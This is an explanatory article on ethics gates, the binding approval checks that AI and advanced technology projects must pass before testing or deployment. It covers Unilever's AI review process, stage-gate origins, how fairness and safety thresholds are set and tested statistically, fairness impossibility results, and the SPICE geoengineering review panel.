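# Ethics gates: binding ethical checks before AI and advanced technology projects are tested or deployed

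## What an ethics gate is and how it works

An ethics gate is a point where a project must stop until someone with authority finds that it meets stated ethical conditions. Companies, research funders, regulators and armed forces use these gates for AI systems and other advanced technology, usually before a team tests a system on people, sells it or switches it on. The conditions can concern harm to people, fairness, privacy, human control, accountability or lawful use. The decision-maker, called the gate authority, may be a single official, a board, a regulator or an automated check.

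An ethics gate differs from other ethics measures because work stops if a project fails the check. Written principles alone do not have this effect. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, gave a government department six principles, including fairness and explainability, in *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023). It described them as "starting points for reflection and deliberation". The guide adds logs and assessments, but a team can still reflect on fairness, record its reflections and continue as planned.

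An advisory opinion comes closer to being an ethics gate, but it isn't binding. Fondazione Bassetti (2013), an Italian foundation concerned with responsible innovation, describes a decision gate in SPICE, a project on injecting particles into the stratosphere to cool the climate. An independent panel evaluated the project and advised the research councils, which were the gate authority because they kept the power to decide. An audit after the fact also falls short of being a gate. It can lead to a fine or a withdrawal, but by then the system has already affected people.

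A check's name often doesn't show whether it is a gate. If managers can ignore a "review board's" refusals, the board is an advisory committee. Even a routine automated test is a gate if it blocks a release.

### The working parts, seen at Unilever

Unilever, the British consumer goods company behind Dove, reviews its AI applications before they go into production. The fullest description, Davenport and Bean's *AI Ethics at Unilever* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 15 November 2023), covers the process as it was that year. The article is favorable to Unilever. It quotes only people who work for the company or founded Holistic AI, the London firm Unilever pays to assess its systems, and it ends by calling their joint process the only current way to keep AI aligned with human well-being.

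Review starts with a trigger, and the main choice is how broad to make it. Unilever's trigger covers any new application that predicts or automates something, even an Excel spreadsheet that scores job candidates. It also covers outside suppliers, because much of the company's AI comes from vendors such as advertising agencies. The employee or supplier must propose the use and the method before developing anything. A trigger this broad makes it hard for a team to argue that its tool is not really AI. It also brings in many harmless cases, such as a cash-flow forecast with no plausible fairness problem, and nobody can examine them all closely.

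The depth of review depends on the risk. The proposer enters the system's purpose, data, type of technology, owner and degree of autonomy into Holistic AI's platform, which scores the risk under headings that include bias, privacy and robustness. Outside experts assess the more complex cases by hand. Davenport later described the first screening as a questionnaire followed by an AI-based application that estimates whether approval is likely, according to MIT Sloan's *How organizations build a culture of AI ethics*. If the software scores a case's risk too low, the case may never reach the experts.

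By October 2025 the starting position was stricter, at least as Unilever's director of data science, Giles Pavey, explained it to a conference of accountants. ICAEW's *How assurance helps to support AI adoption* (2025) reports him saying that a tool that could trigger any of three risk areas (reputation, safety and material financial loss) is rated red until further analysis or mitigation shows that it is amber or green. That puts the burden of proof on the project. Reputation and financial loss are chiefly risks to Unilever. Holistic AI still looks at fairness, but on this description an unfair system would be rated red mostly because it might embarrass the company.

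Next comes the evidence file, meaning the tests, assessments and documents that the project submits. At Unilever it grows in two steps. The proposal comes first, and the reviewers answer it with a list of risks and possible mitigations. Once the application exists, Unilever or the outside assessor runs statistical tests for bias and may check whether the thing works at all. (The company counts ineffectiveness as a risk alongside the ethical ones, and calls the whole exercise AI assurance. Assurance in general means gathering and arguing from evidence to show how far people can rely on a system.)

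*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) treats a gate as a contract that specifies the permitted evidence, a versioned policy, the reviewer's mandate and the form of an acceptable decision. If the evidence lacks a fact that the policy requires, no reviewer, human or software, can decide properly, so the gate must let the reviewer ask for more evidence or decline to decide.

The reviewers check the file against the pass conditions, the requirements that a project must meet before the gate authority may approve it. For example, one Unilever policy requires a human to make any decision that would significantly affect someone's life, and another requires an accountable owner inside the company. Reviewers can check a design against both fairly easily. Local law can add further conditions.

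At Unilever, the gate authority is a senior executive board with members from the legal, human resources, and data and technology departments. Holistic AI supplies assessments, and the board decides. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), a guide for small companies that make medical AI, similarly calls for a formal go/no-go meeting before deployment, attended by leaders with the power to decide, including whoever balances the algorithm's risks against the needs of the business. The people who can stop a project at that meeting also have the most to gain from approving it.

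The basic decisions are to approve, approve with conditions or refuse. A conditional approval lets the project proceed within limits or after named changes. Canale's scheme has five outcomes, because it separates "rework", where the team must change its proposal, from "suspension", where the team must wait for some prerequisite. Unilever assigns a traffic-light rating at triage, after further analysis and after mitigation. In the final rating, green means the system adds no risk. Yellow means some acceptable risk remains and the business owner takes responsibility for it. Red means the system breaks Unilever's standards and should not go into use.

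One red-rated project would have used computer vision to record the attendance of cosmetics sales staff from daily selfies, and also to judge whether their appearance was appropriate. During the review, the team realized that a person would have to check any photo the software flagged and take responsibility for what followed, and the project moved up to yellow. By November 2023, only a handful of several hundred use cases had been rated red, and all of them had moved up to yellow after their proposers resolved the problems. This can be read as success, since the projects changed before launch. But no red-rated case had ended in refusal by then, so there was no evidence of what the board would do with a profitable project whose team could not fix its problems.

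The published accounts of Unilever's process describe no appeal, waiver or fixed trigger for a second review. A project can avoid an ethics gate's restrictions through an appeal or a waiver, or because nothing triggers a second review.

An appeal is a request for another body to reconsider a refusal. It protects against false refusal (the refusal of an acceptable project), but becomes a way to bypass the gate if it goes to the executive who wanted the project. A waiver is an authorised decision to let a project proceed without meeting a pass condition. It differs from conditional approval, which requires further action or sets limits on the project. If nobody records the waiver, an outsider cannot later tell it from a pass. Unilever's yellow rating is strictly an acceptance of residual risk, the risk that remains if the planned safeguards work as intended, rather than a waiver or conditional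 approval.

A re-review trigger is a change in the system, its use or its risk that sends an approved project back to the gate. Unilever has promised to monitor its models, and its 2024 statement *The EU AI Act has arrived* adds that reviewers may recommend continued monitoring. Monitoring helps, but it counts as re-review only if a bad result can suspend the approval. Canale points to a smaller version of the same problem, in which documents change during the review. The rules should specify in advance whether the reviewer freezes one version, repeats the affected checks or reopens the gate. The decision record should also include the policy version, the state of the evidence and the mandate, so that later readers can tell whether the approval covers the system now running.

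In its 2024 statement, Unilever reported 150 assured projects and more than 500 AI systems in operation. The difference may consist of systems that predate the process or low-risk ones that triage cleared quickly, but the figures alone don't establish this. Unilever's *Our position on* page still described the process in June 2026.

### Where a gate gets its force

A refusal has an effect only if the gate authority controls something that the project needs.

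- Money is the simplest case, and Stanford University's funding review uses it by holding back grants until researchers have gone through ethics review.
- Law can close a market, so that a company may not sell a product before it completes a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the product meets legal requirements.
- Command authority does the same work in armed forces and ministries, where subordinates may not field a system without a superior's approval.
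- A contract can entitle a buyer to refuse delivery or payment until the supplier produces the agreed evidence.
- Control of the release software lets an organisation block a launch mechanically, whatever the project team would prefer.

Software control is the least familiar of these. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) describes a design in which each stage of development sends measurements to a gate, which returns a signed decision to pass, block or throttle. The decision comes with the measured values, the thresholds and an audit number. The gate runs as a blocking job, a step in the release pipeline that must succeed before the next one can start.

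An automated gate removes the temptation to approve a project too easily in a meeting, but whoever can edit the thresholds may be tempted to loosen them instead. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026), a framework for AI tools that help security analysts, partly addresses this by putting policy files and evaluation scripts through protected branches and review by a designated code owner, like any other sensitive code. An automated gate is also limited to checking what someone has managed to measure.

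Many gates combine several of these forces. Unilever's gate rests on management authority, and the company also aimed to build it into procurement, information security and privacy review, so that projects would go through it as part of processes they already had to complete.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest model for an ethics gate comes from research ethics. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg trials produced a code for judging physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and later codes followed it. In the United States, the National Research Act of 1974 created a commission to identify the principles behind ethical research on people. The commission's Belmont Report of 18 April 1979 (available from the US Department of Health and Human Services as *Read the Belmont Report*) named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and maximising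 benefit), and justice in who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it.

The report also sets a broad trigger for review, which any activity with an element of research should undergo. But the commission made no specific recommendations for administrative action, and it conceded that its principles could not always settle a particular case beyond dispute. Separate federal regulations give research ethics committees, known in the United States as institutional review boards, the power to stop a study. China's 2026 measures on AI ethics review apply the committee model to AI.

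Drug approval added the gate between a finished product and its market. The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a manufacturer to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but the application took effect automatically after a waiting period if the Food and Drug Administration did not object. Amendments in 1962 required proof that the drug worked and the agency's positive approval, so delays at an overworked agency now kept drugs off the market instead of letting them through by default.

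The term "gate" comes from business management. Robert Cooper, in *The Stage-Gate Model*, dates the first printed use of "stage-gate" to 1988, and Cooper (1990), in *Stage-gate systems*, presented the method as a new tool for managing new products. It divides development into stages, from first concept to launch, with a gate before each one. At each gate, the team presents deliverables agreed in advance, and senior managers, called gatekeepers, judge them against set criteria and choose go, kill, hold or recycle. The gatekeepers control the staff and budget needed for the next stage, and a "go" commits those resources immediately. Cooper insists that the purpose of a gate is to decide on the next investment, not to report progress on the last one.

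Ethics gates borrow nearly all of this process but need different criteria. Cooper uses readiness and business value to screen out weak products. An ethics gate must be able to stop a product even if it meets both criteria. Cooper cites a benchmarking study in which 88% of US firms developing new products used stage-gate, and a later global survey in which about 54% of firms used stage-gate or something similar. Many companies therefore already hold a meeting where they could add an ethical condition.

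### Why one gate is rarely enough

Timing a gate is difficult because of what is now known as the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

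A single gate has to be placed somewhere between the start of a project and its launch. At the start, reviewers have only a plan to judge. Because the harm is not yet visible, the likely error is false clearance, which means approving a project that should have been stopped. A gate just before launch gives reviewers real test results, but by then the company has spent the money and promised customers a date.

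Designers therefore spread several gates along the project, each permitting only a limited step. In *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, for example, Gate 0 permits offline review of a prototype once the team has documented the architecture and the limits on data. Gate 1 permits a pilot in shadow mode, where the tool runs beside the analysts' real work with read-only access, provided that monitoring, analyst training and success criteria are in place. Gate 2 permits controlled production and requires, among other things, results from the pilot that Gate 1 allowed. Each approval exposes people to a little more risk and lets the team gather the information needed for the next decision. Cooper compares the same approach in business to five-card stud poker, where the bets grow as the players see more cards.

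Some proposals start even earlier. *The Moral Check* (2026) sets out four gates, the first of which comes before a developer allocates computing hardware to train a model. This gate covers only whether the purpose is legitimate. The next two gates are scored and cover training and adversarial testing. The final gate requires a score of at least 80 on a composite index. Any critical breach sets the whole index to zero, so high scores elsewhere cannot make up for it.

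Adding gates also adds chances for error. Canale tested three AI models as reviewers on 300 synthetic business projects, each with a series of gates such as procurement, legal, security and architecture. A review counted as correct only if the decision, findings, required actions, evidence and authorisation all met fixed criteria. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was correct at 94.98% of individual gates but got every gate right for only 76.92% of projects. For DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, the figures were 74.18% and 24.67%. Most of the gap arises because errors accumulate across gates. The projects averaged between five and six gates each, and a reviewer who is right 95% of the time will get through that many without a mistake in about three cases out of four. Ordinary rule-based software, given the same rules and structured facts, was correct at all 1,700 gates. The test therefore measured how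 reliably a model could carry out a clear policy, and required little ethical judgement.

A series of gates does not resolve Collingridge's dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma but neglect most of Collingridge's remedies, which included keeping several technical options open, making systems tolerant of error and managing entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes hard to remove. They also worry that attention goes to how to carry out a path already chosen, and too little to which path to choose. The same objection can be made to gates, because a gate authority rules on the project submitted to it and seldom gets to compare that project with the alternatives.

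Collingridge's remedies matter most at the last gate, where a refusal is most disruptive. If the team has kept the old system running and can withdraw the new one, the board can still realistically refuse approval, or reverse its decision after launch. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* formally requires that the tool can be rolled back. Its conditions for stopping the project include the inability to do so, missing audit logs and unresolved privacy concerns.

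## Turning ethical principles into pass conditions

Before a gate authority can check a project for a principle such as fairness, someone has to turn that principle into a pass condition specific enough that two reviewers with the same evidence file would usually agree on whether the project passes. Corrêa and Mönig (2024), in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, a University of Bonn guide for developers, warn that this is hard because ethical questions depend on context and rarely have easy yes-or-no answers. Gates must still produce an answer. They use outright prohibitions, measured thresholds, required procedures and reasoned judgements of risk against benefit, and most need some of each.

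### Prohibitions, thresholds, procedures and judgement

A prohibition rules out a use whatever its benefits. The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and Corrêa and Mönig's only requirement for systems at the top level, "unacceptable", is to terminate them. One example is facial recognition for public surveillance. A prohibition takes little work to apply and isn't negotiable, however accurate the system is. But it works only where the boundary is clear. For fairness, they count a system as unacceptable if it processes sensitive information (or a proxy for it, such as an address that reveals race) and serves applications that "can violate fundamental human rights and values". A hiring tool can do that too, yet they class hiring support as only high-risk. Somebody still has to judge how likely or how serious the violation must be before the ban applies.

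A measured threshold compares a number with a limit. The best-known example in fairness is the four-fifths rule from US employment practice, under which a hiring test attracts scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and software can run it on every release. But a team can improve the number without improving what it is meant to measure. For example, a developer could raise the ratio by selecting extra people from the disadvantaged group at random, which would not help that group's strongest applicants.

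A required procedure obliges the team to do something, such as consult the people a system will affect, so it can cover matters that have no agreed measure. Completing the procedure does little to show that the result is acceptable. Corrêa and Mönig require a bias analysis and open disclosure of possible biases. In their example, a credit model awards good scores to 85% of a majority group and 50% of a minority. A lender that found this gap and published it would have met both requirements. They also require correcting or reducing biased outcomes, but they don't specify how much reduction is enough.

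Judgement is needed where a fixed rule would defeat its own purpose. Suppose a diagnostic tool misses more cases in women than in men, but misses fewer cases in both than doctors do now. A strict rule requiring equal error rates would block the tool and leave women worse off. A board can compare the tool with current practice and ask whether a better tool is available. But judgement is less consistent than a rule. Two boards may weigh the same facts differently, and a board under commercial pressure can usually find a benefit big enough to excuse the risk. Requiring written reasons helps somewhat, particularly if boards must identify who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. Corrêa and Mönig recognise no fixed ranking among their principles, but they regard some trade-offs as untenable where fundamental rights are at stake.

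Thresholds and judgement work well together when the threshold decides only which cases need a justification. US discrimination law has this structure, as Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. People who challenge a hiring test must first show statistically that it disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer must then show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the challengers can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs.

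### Ethical acceptance testing

Software teams use acceptance testing to turn loose requirements into tests that software either passes or fails. The customer and the developers agree what the finished software must do, and the customer accepts it if the tests show that it does. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to ethics. The researchers, from Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, drew their catalogue of reusable practices from 205 academic sources and 69 industry and government sources.

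Ethical acceptance testing begins with an ethical requirement that the customer and the development team both commit to. The team can write it as a "user story", a short description of what a particular person needs from the system, and list it with the rest of the work. Each story then gets one or more tests with clear pass or fail criteria. For a hiring tool, the story might be that an applicant needs the tool to judge her on her ability to do the job and not on her sex. One test could compare selection rates for men and women. Another could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the first name and check that the scores match.

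The team keeps a history of the tests, including who fixed each problem and how. Lu and colleagues suggest appointing a testing leader for each principle, who would also receive the monitoring reports if a problem such as bias appeared after launch. They want the test cases to pass an ethical assessment too, because test data can breach someone's privacy or introduce unfairness. Each case should include the names of the people who wrote it and ran it.

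Much of the tests' value probably comes from writing them. A customer who asked for "fairness" and a developer who promised it may find that they meant different things when they have to agree on a number, and it is better to find this out before the developer builds the system. But Lu and colleagues describe the tests as a contract between the customer and the development team, which leaves out the job applicants. An employer and a vendor could agree on a lenient test that suits them both. The catalogue counts people affected by AI decisions, such as loan applicants, as stakeholders, so a gate could require someone who represents them to approve the criteria too.

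### Conditions built into release software

The surest way to make an acceptance test binding is to have the release software run it. Jasper Catapang sets out a full set of conditions that work this way in *Building the ethical AI framework of the future*, which is also the source of the blocking job and signed decisions described in the previous section. Catapang divides a system's life into four stages and puts three gates at each. A metric gate checks numbers, a governance gate checks legal and procedural duties, and an "Eco gate" checks carbon, energy and water use against a budget. Any single breach blocks the system, so a model that passes on accuracy and fairness can still be stopped because its projected emissions are too high.

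The running example is a customer-support chatbot that works in several languages.

| Stage | Metric gate | Governance gate | Environmental gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Each language supplies at least 10% of the training text | Data rights and consent | Estimated energy and water for storing and processing data |
| Training and alignment | Rates of favourable outcomes differ between groups by no more than 0.1 | Lawful handling of protected attributes, diverse annotators | Electricity, carbon and water for each training cycle |
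| Deployment | Mean toxicity score below 0.05 on a set of hostile prompts | Human sign-off for high-risk uses | Projected emissions against the organisation's budget |
| Monitoring | Drift in responses no higher than 0.15 over 30 days, and no more than five user harm reports a month | Deadlines for mitigation, communication and escalation | Measured emissions, for instance 50 kg of CO₂-equivalent per million queries |

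(The drift figure is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one statistical distribution has moved from another. A breach triggers retraining.)

Catapang describes three escalation paths. If the gap between language groups exceeds its limit, the software blocks the release and opens a repair ticket containing the failing examples. A responsible-AI reviewer may approve the release only after the system passes the check again. If toxicity rises sharply after alignment training, the software also restores the last model that passed, and a safety lead signs off on the repair and the new test report. If projected emissions exceed the budget, the software throttles or blocks the release and proposes a smaller or compressed model, and the platform owner records the trade-offs and signs the release record. The emissions path does not explicitly require the system to pass again, so an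 owner who signs while it is still over budget is granting a waiver.

The thresholds are illustrations, and Catapang expects them to vary by domain. In one worked example, the chatbot recommends a refund to 65% of one group and 55% of another. Catapang treats the difference of 0.10 as a breach, but the rule applies only above 0.1. Small slips like this matter more in software than on paper, because software following the rule exactly would let the release through, while a human reviewer would probably see what the rule was meant to do.

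Nobody yet knows how well these gates work. Catapang reports no results and deliberately separates the design from its empirical validation, arguing that researchers who adjust thresholds after seeing the outcomes will make any gate look better than it is. The paper includes a preregistered protocol, a study plan fixed before the data come in. Researchers would collect 150 proposed changes to systems and 40 incidents from systems in use. Two reviewers who do not know the gates' decisions would label each item safe or risky, and a third would settle disagreements. The main results would be the share of safe items that the gates blocked and the share of risky items that they passed, with 95% confidence intervals.

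The protocol has two weak points. It leaves the exact thresholds to a time-stamped file that researchers must complete before the analysis, so readers cannot yet judge whether the thresholds are sensible. It also removes items from the main analysis, and reports them separately, if reviewers' agreement on them stays too low after discussion. Those items are likely to be the ethically difficult ones, and a gate will look more accurate without them.

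### When the measurement is uncertain

A tool can fail one common fairness test and pass another on the same data. Suppose a vendor tries a hiring tool on 200 applicants from each of two groups, and it selects 60 from the first (30%) and 44 from the second (22%). The ratio of the rates is 0.22/0.30, or 0.73, so the tool fails the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The difference between the rates is 0.08, which is within Catapang's limit of 0.1.

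Chance also affects the ratio, since another 400 applicants would have produced a somewhat different one. To find the range, statisticians usually take the logarithm of the ratio, which is −0.310 here. Its standard error is √(1/60 − 1/200 + 1/44 − 1/200), or about 0.171. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −0.646 to 0.026, which converts back to a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 1.03 for the ratio. The results are therefore compatible with a tool that selects the second group at about half the rate of the first, or with one that selects both at the same rate.

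US agencies foresaw the problem when they issued the four-fifths rule in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, while a smaller gap may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. Raghavan and Kim stress that four-fifths was a rule of thumb to guide the agencies' enforcement, never a rule of law, and courts treat a ratio below 0.8 as neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but if the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have shown an adverse impact on men.

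Courts tend to ask instead whether the gap could have arisen by chance, using cutoffs of 10%, 5% or 1%. This does not settle the example either, because a standard chi-squared test on the 60 and 44 selections gives a probability of about 7%, which is significant at the 10% cutoff but not at 5%.

The rule's official standing is also weakening. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the guidelines that contain it, the National Law Review reported before any final rule had appeared. The commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. A company that uses 0.8 as a pass condition should have its own reason for the number.

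The gate authority needs a rule for uncertain results, and that rule determines who bears the burden of proof. The table shows how three possible rules would apply to the example and to two other tools, each tested on 200 applicants per group.

| Pass condition | 60 and 44 selected (interval 0.52 to 1.03) | 60 and 60 selected (0.74 to 1.35) | 60 and 33 selected (0.38 to just over 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
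| The observed ratio is at least 0.8 | Block | Pass | Block |
| The whole interval is above 0.8 | Block | Block | Block |
| At least part of the interval is above 0.8 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Using the observed ratio alone ignores the uncertainty, and the tool in the example would have passed if it had selected four more people from the second group. Requiring the whole interval to clear 0.8 is strict and puts the burden of proof on the project. Even a tool that selected 60 people from each group would fail, and it would need about 360 applicants per group to pass with equal selection rates of 30%. Under the most lenient condition, whoever objects has the burden of proof. A tool can then pass while selecting one group at little more than half the rate of the other, which gives vendors an incentive to run small tests.

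Before launch, the project should bear the burden of proof. The vendor holds the data, chose the size of the test and profits from approval, while applicants usually have no way to test the tool themselves. In court, challengers present their evidence first, but they are challenging a practice that already exists and has left a record. The strict condition would, however, shut out small employers that will never see 360 applicants from each group, even if their tool is fair.

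If the result is inconclusive, the gate authority should therefore neither approve the tool nor finally refuse it. It can keep the tool out of real decisions while the vendor collects more evidence, either by pooling results from several employers or by running a pilot in shadow mode, with the scores hidden from recruiters. The extra data may still not be enough. If the true rates are 30% and 22%, the interval could be expected to fall wholly below 0.8 only with about 3,000 applicants in each group. At some point the authority has to stop waiting and ask, as a court would, whether the tool predicts job performance and whether a less discriminatory tool would do as well.

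### How many tests show that a failure is rare

For severe failures, such as a medical chatbot recommending a lethal dose, the pass condition is usually a very low failure rate. Suppose a gate requires 95% confidence that the failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. To show this, a team would need to test about 3,000 randomly sampled cases without a failure, so 100 tests are far too few.

Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of tests. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that only just misses the condition has p = 0.001, and the gate should have no more than a 5% chance of letting it through by luck. So n must be large enough that

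0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

The team needs 2,995 tests, all without a failure. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the number of tests needed is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing a rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 tests without a failure, and showing one below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

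A single failure raises the number of tests needed to about 4,740, though it does not prove that the system is too dangerous. Good systems will also often fail the zero-failure test. A system that fails in 1 of every 2,000 cases is twice as safe as required, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. To have a reasonable chance of passing, a team needs a system far safer than the limit requires, or a larger test that allows a few failures.

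The calculation depends on the tests being independent and representative, and both are hard to achieve. If the team writes 100 prompts and rewords each one 30 times, a fault will tend to appear in all the versions of a prompt or in none. In the worst case, the 3,000 tests provide no more information than 100 would, which supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100. The tests also have to resemble real use. A failure rate for typical use is a poor guide to what an attacker will find by searching for the one request in a million that breaks the system.

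A system with a severe failure rate of just under 1 in 1,000 could still produce almost 1,000 severe failures in a million cases. For the worst harms, a gate therefore needs conditions beyond test counts, such as limits on use or a person who checks each output before anyone acts on it.

The same arithmetic limits what Catapang's protocol could establish. If 30 of its 150 proposed changes were risky and the gates stopped every one, the true rate of false clearance could still be as high as about 10%.

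### Fairness criteria that cannot all hold

A careful company might try to avoid choosing a fairness measure by requiring all of them. For many tools this is mathematically impossible.

The proof came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Angwin and colleagues argued that it was biased because its errors were lopsided. It was more likely to label Black defendants as higher-risk than they really were, and white defendants as lower-risk. Other analysts replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set out three conditions that capture what the two sides wanted:

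- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 30%, about 30% are in fact arrested again, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who are not arrested again have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who are arrested again have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of each group is arrested again.

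The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let b be a group's base rate, x the average score of those who are not arrested again, and y the average score of those who are. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of the whole group must equal b. That gives (1 − b)x + by = b, which rearranges to

x = [b / (1 − b)] × (1 − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, b/(1 − b) differs too, so the equation can hold for both groups only when y is 1 and x is 0, which means perfect prediction.

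Suppose 50% of the first group and 20% of the second are arrested again, the scores are calibrated, and people who are arrested again average 0.8 in both groups. People who are not arrested again then average 0.2 in the first group and 0.05 in the second. Their average score is therefore four times as high in the first group, although the tool meets the other two conditions exactly.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for tools that give a yes-or-no prediction, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Suppose a tool labels some people high-risk. Its precision is the share of those people who are in fact arrested again, its miss rate is the share of future arrestees whom it labels low-risk, and its false alarm rate is the share of everyone else whom it labels high-risk. The four quantities obey an identity:

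false alarm rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate).

If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect tool with the same precision and miss rate for both must have different false alarm rates, unless it never catches anyone. For example, with a precision of 70% and a miss rate of 30%, the false alarm rate is 30% for a group with a base rate of 50% and 7.5% for a group with a base rate of 20%.

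A gate that required a tool to meet all of these criteria exactly would therefore block every imperfect tool for groups with different base rates, in effect imposing a ban that nobody had decided on. Small tolerances do not help, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Large tolerances do allow tools to pass, but they mean accepting a real gap on at least one measure. Going back to human decision-makers does not avoid the problem either, since the theorem covers any way of assigning scores.

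So the gate authority has to choose, and Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend an option. A sensible starting point is to ask who each error harms. If a high score can keep someone in jail, there is a strong case for prioritizing equal false alarm rates. Calibration matters most when a professional takes the score at face value, as a doctor might, because a 30% risk should then mean the same thing for every patient.

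The authority should also examine the outcome the tool predicts. COMPAS predicts arrests, so if the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, even a perfectly calibrated score will reproduce that difference. According to Lu and colleagues, developers usually resolve conflicts between principles by following one and overriding the rest. A gate can at least require them to give reasons for the criterion they chose and report the gaps on the others.

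### Who sets the thresholds, and when

Statisticians can estimate how many people a tool will wrongly reject at a given threshold, but their expertise does not determine how many wrongful rejections are acceptable. The project team knows the system best but also has the most to gain from a permissive threshold. Catapang proposes written justification and independent review to guard against such thresholds, but concedes that some risk of gaming remains.

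Leaving thresholds to senior management may mean that nobody sets them. *Implementing AI Ethics* (Agbese et al., 2023) reports interviews with ten executives and consultants from Finnish software companies. The interviewees generally treated privacy as a legal requirement. They could see robustness fitting into risk management, and social and environmental well-being into sustainability work, but the researchers found no comparable place for the other ethical requirements, including fairness. The sample was small and recruited through personal contacts, but the findings fit the common experience that companies attend first to the requirements that carry a penalty.

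Law or company policy can set minimum conditions, and a body outside the project can set the thresholds for each use. That body should hear from the people affected by the system's errors, as Corrêa and Mönig recommend for design decisions generally. The project team can supply technical facts and propose stricter limits, but it should not be able to loosen the limits already set.

The thresholds also have to be set before anyone sees the results. A team that already knows the hiring tool's ratio is 0.73 can switch to the difference in rates, where the tool's 0.08 passes, or argue that only a gap significant at the 5% level should count, in which case the tool also passes. Both positions have respectable defenders, so the team could talk itself into either one without being dishonest.

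Repeated testing causes the same problem. A system that fails in 1 of every 1,000 cases has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure. If the team can run five fresh sets of tests and submit the best run, the chance rises to about 23%. The pass condition should therefore specify the measure, the limit, the groups to compare, the number of tests, the number of attempts and the treatment of inconclusive results. The evidence file should include every run.

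People who set a threshold before they have any data may set it badly. Lu and colleagues accept that ethical acceptance tests may need to be amended often as requirements change. A pilot can provide that data, if the team uses one set to choose the threshold and another to judge the system. Later corrections should apply to the next version. If the gate authority lowers a threshold for a project that has already missed it, it is granting a waiver, which someone outside the project should have to sign.

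## Ethics boards that must approve work before it starts

When a pass condition calls for judgement, a board with members from outside the project team often makes the decision. Three such boards have binding power for different reasons. In the UK, research councils controlled the money for one contested experiment. At Stanford University, a funder withholds grants until the board approves the work. In China, the law requires review for a wide range of AI research and development. All three boards review work before it starts, so they mostly judge plans and forecasts.

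### SPICE and its balloon

SPICE, the British geoengineering project mentioned earlier, planned a very small field test. Engineers would fly a tethered balloon about one kilometre up and pump water to it through a hose, to learn how a version 20 kilometres tall might behave. They would spray a bathtub or two of water, too little to affect the climate. But the equipment was a step towards a system that could affect it, so the research councils made funding for the flight conditional on passing a gate. The project's laboratory work on particles and its climate modelling did not have to pass the gate.

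Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten describe the gate in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). It is an insiders' account, since Macnaghten chaired the panel. The gate had five criteria:

- The team has identified and managed the main risks of the test, and what remains is acceptable.
- The test complies with the relevant regulations.
- The team will explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to everyone concerned.
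- The team has described future uses and their effects, and has a way to revisit them as new information arrives.
- The team has a way to find out what the public and other interested groups think of those uses.

The criteria on safety and regulation would apply to any outdoor engineering test. The other criteria concern what the test might lead to, and they require the team to complete certain tasks but don't specify what it must find.

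The panel met in June 2011 and judged that the team had met the criteria on safety and regulation. It wanted more work on the other three, including a communications plan, a review of the wider social and ethical questions, and more engagement with interested groups. In September, weeks before the planned flight, the councils postponed it so that the team could do this work. Environmental groups were also campaigning against the flight that month, so the panel's advice may not have been the only pressure on the councils.

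In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, called off the flight. The main reasons he gave were that no agreed rules existed for governing such experiments, and that people connected with the project had filed a patent application for similar delivery technology before SPICE, which raised a possible conflict of interest.

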